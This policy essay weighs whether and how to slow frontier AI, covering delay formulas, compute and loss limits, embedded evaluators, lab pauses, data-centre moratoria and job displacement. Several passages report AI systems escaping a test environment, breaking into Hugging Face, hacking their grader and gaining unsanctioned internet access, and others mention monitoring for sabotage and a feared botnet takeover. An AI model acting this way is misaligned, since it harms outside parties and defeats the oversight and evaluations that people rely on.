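This was roughly why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that the question then was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were too weak to deceive anybody effectively or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that current models can teach researchers a lot about what goes wrong and how to prevent it, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could therefore greatly reduce the risk. He has proposed a three-step plan for gaining that time. In the formula's terms, he believes that *k* used to be close to zero and is now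 high. If two years of work removed 80% of the risk, *k* would be about 0.8, and the best delay in the original example would be 2.6 years.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks this is far too little. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

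Slow safety progress alone can't justify such a long delay. With *k* = 0.1 and the original 10% risk, the best delay is zero. If the risk is 50%, the best delay is 16 years. People who want to wait until 2040 must therefore believe that the risk is high, that the loss would be far greater than the benefits of going faster, or both. Amodei could agree with them about how slowly safety research progresses and still disagree about the delay.

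Companies are offering much shorter delays. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI for the first 14 days after training it. Even with *k* = 0.5, two weeks of safety work would reduce a 10% risk only to 9.8%. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and a small first step, and it would apply to each new frontier model. But Häggström is right that it is tiny compared with any of the delays under discussion.

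A society also needs time to adapt. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs wrote in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement quoted in Reece (2026), that companies, governments and the wider public may need a way to gain time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) supports the statement out of concern that enormous change in a very short time would strain social institutions that are already fragile. Schools could use the time to rewrite their exams, and courts could use it to work out who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes.

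But people can't fully adapt to something they have never used. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that living with weak models lets a society build up defences gradually, like an immune system. People who suppress a danger until their protection fails may first meet it in its strongest form. A bank that has dealt with clumsy AI fraud for three years is probably better prepared for skilled AI fraud than one that has never seen any. This favours slowing the development of stronger models while people continue to use weaker ones. That approach would also suit countries such as India, which is not building the most advanced models. Analysts told CNA that wider adoption is a more immediate concern there (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026).

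Amodei mentions public deliberation more briefly, as a further benefit of slowing down. Deliberation need not lengthen the delay, since a parliament can hold hearings while researchers work on safety. Researchers can also estimate *k*, but they have no special authority to decide how much a 75-year-old's chance of a cure should count against a child's risk of dying in a disaster. Without public discussion, whoever sets the date will make that judgment for voters.

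### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a much longer period of deliberation, called the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything that closes off other possibilities. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that it would be reasonable to spend many centuries getting such decisions right, because civilisation could last for millions of years. Giving AI systems values that nobody can later change would be one such decision, and settling other star systems might be another.

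The formula shows why concern for future generations leads to longer delays. If counting them makes the loss a hundred times greater while the yearly harm from waiting stays the same, the best delay in the example rises from 3.2 to 12.4 years with fast safety progress, and from zero to 78 years with slow progress. But a long halt in progress would also deprive future people of some benefits, so the yearly harm would probably rise too.

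The economist Robin Hanson objected to the long reflection in a 2021 blog post, *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argues that irreversible change is normal, because many people's small choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would require something like a world government, with far more intrusive powers than it would need to stop a nuclear war or a pandemic. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the period required broad agreement, a small group could block it forever. The long reflection might then lock in a particular kind of society, which is the outcome it is supposed to prevent.

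A defender could partly answer the objection by saying that the reflection need only postpone a handful of momentous decisions while ordinary life goes on. But the contraceptive pill changed family life and sexual morality in much of the world within a generation, and a committee on momentous decisions might not have stopped it.

Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important choices. His criticism is therefore only a weak argument against a three-year delay in releasing one class of AI system. It does support giving any delay an expiry date, so that the delay's supporters have to win the argument again to extend it.

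### The case against delay

Calls to slow AI down have met public opposition, including Ravi Kumar S's opinion essay *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (TIME, September 2026). The most obvious objection to delay is the loss of life. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one in ten of the deaths that now occur, a one-year delay would lead to about six million more deaths. Delay would also reduce economic output. If AI adds 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth, a one-year delay leaves output about 1.8% lower in every later year than it would otherwise have been. Poor countries have the most to lose from slower growth, as long as they would get a share of the gains.

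A delay need not sacrifice all of these benefits, however. Researchers could keep using existing models to look for drugs while companies trained more powerful ones more slowly. Faster development would not bring some of the benefits any sooner, because clinical trials and hospital budgets hold them up. Speed can also cause delays. John Thornhill warns in *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke a furious public backlash and excessive regulation. Opposition to nuclear power grew in this way after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Supporters of delay should still admit that some people would die waiting for treatments that faster AI development would have produced.

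Matthew Barnett objects to delay on grounds of freedom. He argues that slowing AI by regulation generally means using force to stop people from adopting something they want, so it is odd to call the slower transition more voluntary. A patient who wants to try an AI-designed treatment and a company that wants to sell it both lose a choice. Barnett accepts that force might be justified if it brought about a greater good, but he thinks those who would use it bear the burden of proof.

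This argument is strong when whoever adopts the technology bears the risk, as a dying patient mostly does, but much weaker when the risk falls on others who never agreed to it. If a company trains a system that has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, its neighbours can't opt out, so going ahead overrides their wishes just as a ban would override the company's. Individual choices can also add up to an outcome that hardly anybody chose, as in the tax authority example. Barnett's argument therefore supports narrow restrictions, with exemptions for people who endanger only themselves, more than it supports having no restrictions.

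A badly designed delay could also make matters worse, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it might. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept one later, when it would help. If chips and algorithms continue to improve during a pause on training, AI may leap forward when it ends, giving society no chance to get used to the steps in between. Enforcement may require a powerful control apparatus, and a pause meant to be brief may become permanent. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) also thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume in a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which would let development go faster while institutions are coping and slow it when they are not, but he complains that nobody has explained how this would work in practice.

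Some critics suspect the motives of the companies asking for more time. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that they may be sincere but argues that slower progress would also be strategically useful to the leading labs. Amodei himself says that one advantage of a coordinated slowdown is that those labs could do safety work without giving up their commercial lead. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but a company that profits from a delay should not decide how long it lasts.

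## Slowing the development of the most capable systems

To pace AI development, a company or government has to choose a measure of progress, set a limit, check that developers stay within it, act against those who don't, and say when the limit will end. In the second half of 2026, the leading AI companies asked for help with this, published some of the data needed for a limit, and began giving outside evaluators access. They had not agreed on a limit by early December.

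### A request for the option

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They thought their companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

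The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told *Fortune* that they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The number of signatures grew quickly. A launch-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, as had 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind lab, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes. The signatories were a small minority, but they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief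 scientist Shengjia Zhao.

A security breach had alarmed many of them. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, one of several critics quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the usual answer, that a company that stops alone loses ground to the others. This risk explains why no company would stop for a year, but it doesn't excuse doing nothing, and OpenAI did stop some of its work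 for short periods within two months.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the statement far too mild. If engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he wrote, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording allowed so many people to sign. He is probably right, but the vagueness also makes the signatures poor evidence that these people would accept any particular limit.

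### Training compute

The simplest limit would be a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An inspector with access to the records can calculate this number from the chips used and how long they ran. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, would take about 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act.

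Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, and says that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high. A pacing rule for models above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of these models, and outsiders would have had trouble telling which ones it covered.

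A fixed compute limit also gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two thirds every year. After two years, a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one that needs nine times the limit today. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year, and a legislature that took two years to change it would always be far behind.

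### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss comes closer to measuring what a training run has achieved. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 0.9, the geometric average of these probabilities is about 41%. Better algorithms and extra compute both reduce loss, so a limit on how low loss can go would cover both.

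In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a sample of the company's own code that had been kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A compute limit would apply only to the part of this change that came from bigger training runs.

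Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large that part was. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and so applied two years of research and a lot of unused computing power at once. If so, some of the acceleration was a one-off, and a compute limit might have restricted the scaling-up. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude is therefore better evidence against compute limits than OpenAI's curve.

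Pretraining loss also has a large gap, because it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that companies do after pretraining. This training rewards a model for good answers and teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. The table shows four OpenAI models that Kaplan uses as examples. The figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article.

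| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Three Claude Sonnet models have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a government that had watched only loss would have seen little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived in that period.

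Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its loss figure by changing how it trains or how it formats the test, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves.

### Capability scores and AI's share of research

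Capability scores come closest to measuring what the public cares about, but once models have mastered a test, it can't show whether the next model is more capable. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 100% in eight months. METR has the same problem with the abilities that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A developer also learns a model's score only after training it, whereas researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be.

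The measures diverged in 2026, when OpenAI's loss figures broke sharply from their earlier trend but two capability indexes did not. METR researchers have suggested that the gap could arise because models differ in how well they use several output tokens, the small pieces of text they produce. This is only a hypothesis, from a research note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)).

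The July signatories warned of AI that speeds up its own development, so it would make sense to measure how much AI research AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring this, as well as how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

The share of work that AI does is easy to confuse with how much AI speeds that work up. Willison says Anthropic's own AI tool writes 80% of the company's code. Suppose writing code used to take 40% of a researcher's time, and AI now does 80% of that coding instantly. That saves 32% of their time, so research goes 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.5, times as fast. If AI instantly did 80% of all the research work, research would go five times as fast.

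Direct estimates of the speed-up vary widely. METR (2026) lists one self-reported estimate of about four times and another of about two, and urges caution with both. Anthropic reported that a model had increased the company's merged lines of code eightfold, but more code doesn't mean proportionally more research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, puts the speed-up from AI labour at a factor of about two. A limit that applied once AI doubled the speed of research might already be in force or might be years away, depending on which estimate the regulator accepted.

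Kaplan wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is sensible because a company that games one measure would probably still be caught by another. But it also gives companies more grounds for dispute when one measure crosses its limit and the others don't.

### Setting the limit and lifting it

Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. A company might agree, for example, not to train a model with a loss below 0.7 until its monitors could catch 95% of deliberate sabotage attempts in a test. Companies would then have a reason to pay for safety research, because reaching the milestone would allow them to cross the limit.

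*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for frontier developers, would have a company stop some of its work when tests find something dangerous in a model, and resume once the model meets safety thresholds. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed it. Those conditions give the public a say that Pachocki's milestones don't, but there is no measure of consensus, so people who wanted the ban to continue could always say that consensus hadn't been reached.

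Another approach is to limit how companies use their computing power. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes capping the compute that companies use to improve capabilities while leaving them free to use the rest for safety work and serving customers. These activities are hard to tell apart, since a company under a cap would be tempted to relabel capability research as safety research. Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful cases as capability work because they would rather restrict some harmless research than let useful capability research through.

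The design of a limit also affects whether pacing protects the companies already in front, as critics commonly charge. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 160 on a capability index and a rival's scores 150. A ceiling of 160 for everybody stops the leader and lets the rival catch up. A rule that nobody may gain more than ten points a year lets the leader keep its ten-point lead for as long as the rule lasts. Pachocki's common limits are closer to a ceiling, while Amodei has called for limits on the rate of progress. Amodei's position doesn't prove a selfish motive, because limiting speed is also the natural way to give safety work time to keep up. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace Amodei wants to set.

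Compliance costs also favour large companies. If testing a model costs $10 million, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, but a start-up may give up. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such safety rules to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. It lists restricting open-source models as one of Amodei's aims. Anthropic replies that it has never advocated banning open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. A government could reduce large companies' advantage by paying for the tests itself and exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

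### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face incident also worried him, because the agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

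His plan has three steps, which Amodei says companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team from outside organisations ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step on its own and called on governments to require it of others.
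2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors can't legally agree on everything.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everybody complies.

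The first step would make it possible to check whether a promise to slow down is being kept. Only the second and third would slow development, but they would be of little use until the first is in place.

Rivals responded surprisingly warmly. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company was considering slowing its development of AI tools. OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards.

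On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement asks for four layers of checks on the companies, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord gives companies a starting point for common standards, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". Basu summarizes its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing, which falls short of limiting progress.

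Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a real limit might also conflict with antitrust law, though Hanley and Rao (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026) call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The third step stalled within three weeks of the essay, when Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026).

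### What the embedded evaluators may publish

Anthropic carried out its commitment in October. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), said that six METR staff had employee-like access and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

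OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies have decent reasons for these terms, since an evaluator's report could reveal trade secrets or explain how to attack a model. But some of the information that a pacing agreement needs is confidential for commercial reasons. Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's loss figures because they show competitors where the company stands. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that an unredacted METR report on Anthropic contained similar figures weeks or months before the company shared its own curve. If he is right, evaluators had access to the most useful number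 for pacing before the public did.

As a partial fix, an evaluator could publish whether a company had stayed within its limit and give the underlying figures only to a regulator. Parliament and voters would then know about a breach straight away without learning how the model works. Bank examiners can do more than report because they work for a regulator with legal powers. METR's staff are inside Anthropic because the company agreed to have them there, and they cannot order it to stop anything.

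### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice paused some of its development. On 18 August 2026, about a month after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

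OpenAI made several changes, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

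These pauses answer part of Sinofsky's complaint, because a company in the middle of a race did stop its most valuable work. The pauses were short, but eleven days held back more progress in late 2026 than it would have earlier, because at the rates Cotra and Denain measured, pretraining loss now falls as far in eleven days as it once did in eleven weeks.

One weakness of these pauses as a model for pacing is that OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, before its embedded assessors had arrived. The company stopped to repair its containment, so it could resume as soon as it was satisfied with the repair. A pause to let courts or schools catch up would have no such clear endpoint, and no company has tried one.

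### Who can block a model, and with what proof

The US government has already held back frontier models without a law written for the purpose. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. Nolan describes these restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. These cases show that the government can act quickly, but developers can't plan around unwritten rules, and voters can't judge whether officials applied them fairly.

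Trump's executive order of June 2026 is less strict. The White House described it as a voluntary collaboration with companies (Fortune, 2026). An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model, and the signed order gives it 30 (PPC Land). The administration shortened the period after objections from industry.

Congress has competing proposals for stricter rules. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block or reverse a release if independent assessors found the risk unacceptable, according to the summary in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. That bill set a much higher standard of proof, requiring the government to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

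| Arrangement | Who can stop a release | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nobody, because taking part is voluntary | Officials get 30 days to examine a model |
| Export controls, as used in summer 2026 | The administration | Few published rules |
| Amodei's June proposal | The government | Independent assessors find an unacceptable risk in one of four areas |
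| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |

Suppose evaluators find that a model has a 3% chance of helping someone cause a pandemic over the next two years. Under the June proposal, the assessors could call that risk unacceptable and the government could block the model. Under the leaked bill, the company's lawyers would point out that a 3% chance over two years is hardly imminent, and they might well win. An imminence requirement suits pacing especially poorly, because the aim of pacing is to act before the danger is close. A court hearing does, however, protect companies from a president who wants to punish them.

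Safety advocates called the leaked bill weaker than the main AI safety bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The leaked bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Representative Ted Lieu has linked the July statement to a separate AI "kill-switch" bill. The argument that safety laws serve large companies has some force here, since the rules Anthropic drafted would make it hard for the government to stop the company.

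None of the arrangements in the table limits training or a company's own use of an unreleased model. The June proposal also excludes models below a compute threshold. Kaplan's figures suggest that a threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt many of his company's models from testing.

### Stopping data centres

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, saying it would give democracy a chance to catch up. This would slow AI by restricting the physical infrastructure it depends on. Data centres are hard to hide, and their builders need land, power and permits, so a government can verify a construction ban more easily than a limit on a model's loss. Towns and states also have some leverage because they can withhold permits.

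A ban on building data centres would take time to work and would affect more than frontier development. If a data centre takes two years to build, a ban passed today would have little effect on available computing power until the projects already under way were finished. Companies could go on training models in the centres they have, and better algorithms would continue to let them do more with the same chips. Data centres also run existing models for hospitals, schools and firms. When chips ran short, companies would have to choose between serving these customers and training their next model, and a company in a race might choose the next model. The ban could then slow the adoption of AI more than the development of more capable systems.

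Firms that already own large data centres might also benefit, because they would face less new competition and could charge more for the computing power they rent out. Builders could also move to other countries, taking jobs and tax revenue with them.

No national moratorium is in force. It would need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress, and Trump backed more data centres on the day the companies signed his voluntary AI safety accord (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026)). Local and state politics may matter more. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

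A moratorium would give a democracy more time to make decisions about AI if it specified what had to happen before it ended, such as passing a law on testing frontier models and setting up a regulator with enough staff to apply it. Without those conditions, lawmakers could spend the time arguing about whether to extend the moratorium.

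## Slowing the replacement of workers

Limits on training leave existing models in use, so a society that wants more time to adjust to the replacement of workers also needs rules for employers and needs to know how fast workers are being replaced. The best studies from 2026 found a large change for young people in certain kinds of job and little change for everyone else.

### How fast AI is displacing workers

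US employment figures for November 2026 were weak, but nobody can tell from them how much AI contributed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected 90,000 new ones, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in a month and by a million over the year. One economist quoted in Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) interprets this as full employment, with hardly anybody left to hire.

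Employers give reasons when they announce layoffs, so those announcements are a more direct source. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 announced cuts in November, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 20,992 of them (28%) to AI, more than sixteen times the October number, bringing the AI total for the first eleven months of the year to 142,393, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Such a volatile count is a poor guide to a trend, and a company with falling sales may prefer to attribute layoffs to AI. Announced cuts for all reasons over those eleven months were down 41% from the same period in 2025, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

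A survey of workers suggests that far more people have lost jobs to AI than the 214,218 Challenger has counted since 2023. YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, and about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion (SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026)). If the sample is representative of the roughly 160 million American workers, 3% is almost five million people. Challenger's count is too low because many dismissals never reach the news. Dismissed workers often have to guess at the reason, though, so the survey estimate may well be too high.

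The best-known evidence concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

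Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Firms mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it mainly as an aid.

A 19% gap doesn't mean that AI eliminated 19% of these jobs. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The groups now have 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although just as many people have jobs as before. This may partly explain why *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Including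 graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or had not yet started looking, made the unemployment rate almost two percentage points higher but did not reveal an increase from earlier summers.

Other data support the finding about hiring. *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compares industries within each US state, using Census Bureau records. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, while firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people in total as other firms.

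It is less clear that AI caused the decline. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates, while others blamed overhiring by technology companies or distortions from remote work. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy. The gap in the ADP data remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and account for interest rates, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger than in national surveys. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to be behind young graduates' weak job market. AI has probably prevented some hires, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

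Unemployment claims could give early warning of displacement, and California now tracks them by occupation. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide rise in claims from occupations exposed to AI through May 2026, although claims did rise among exposed graduates, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. But only people with enough previous earnings can claim, so the data leave out graduates who never get a first job, the group for whom other evidence of displacement is strongest.

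Use of AI at work has spread much faster than job loss. By some estimates that Hyman and colleagues cite, the share of businesses using it rose from under 10% in 2022 to over 50% by February 2026. Firms in the New York Fed's district more often reported retraining workers in exposed occupations than hiring fewer of them (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). This is reassuring about the first years of adoption but weaker evidence about the next few, because most of these studies end by the summer of 2026, before much stronger models were released that autumn. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics already expects office and administrative jobs to be among those that shrink most over the next decade, partly because of AI (Claims Journal, 2026).

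### Why firms may automate too fast

A firm that replaces an accountant with software saves her salary. She loses income while she retrains or looks for work, and the firm has no reason to count that loss. Economists don't usually consider this a market failure, because if the software is cheaper, the gains could in principle more than compensate her. In *Inefficient Automation* (2022), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi show that firms can automate too fast even when the automation is worthwhile and the government doesn't want to redistribute income.

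Their model has two frictions: displaced workers need time to move into new occupations, and they can't borrow enough against their future wages to live normally in the meantime. Automation has costs early on and produces most of its gains later. In a simplified version with two years, a firm spends *x* now for a return of *y* next year if *y*/(1 + *r*) is greater than *x*, where *r* is the market interest rate. A displaced worker who can't borrow values an extra dollar next year at

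*β*·*u*′(*c*₁)/*u*′(*c*₀)

dollars today. Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ are what she consumes this year and next, *u*′ is how much an extra dollar is worth to her, and *β* is her patience.

Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she has twice as much to spend. She lives on $20,000 while retraining and $40,000 afterwards, and *β* is 0.97. A dollar next year is then worth only about 49 cents to her today, while at 3% interest it is worth 97 cents to the firm. The firm would willingly spend $100 this year to get $110 next year, but the same trade would be very bad for her. Rapid automation pushes the whole economy towards such trades while many people are in her position.

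Beraja and Zorzi assume that the government can't lend to every displaced worker or compensate each one exactly, either of which would solve the problem directly. Under that assumption, a tax that slows automation while workers are moving to other work makes the economy more efficient, and the government can drop the tax once they have moved. In their calibrated model, the best policy raises welfare by about 4%, and slowing automation remains valuable even with generous social insurance.

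Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Gradualism* (2022), but their argument depends on caring more about a dollar for people who have lost income. A new technology lowers wages in one part of the economy, and workers can leave only gradually. If it arrives slowly, more of them get out before wages fall far. In simplified form, the best tax on the technology at a given time is

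*τ* = (*g* − 1)·*h*

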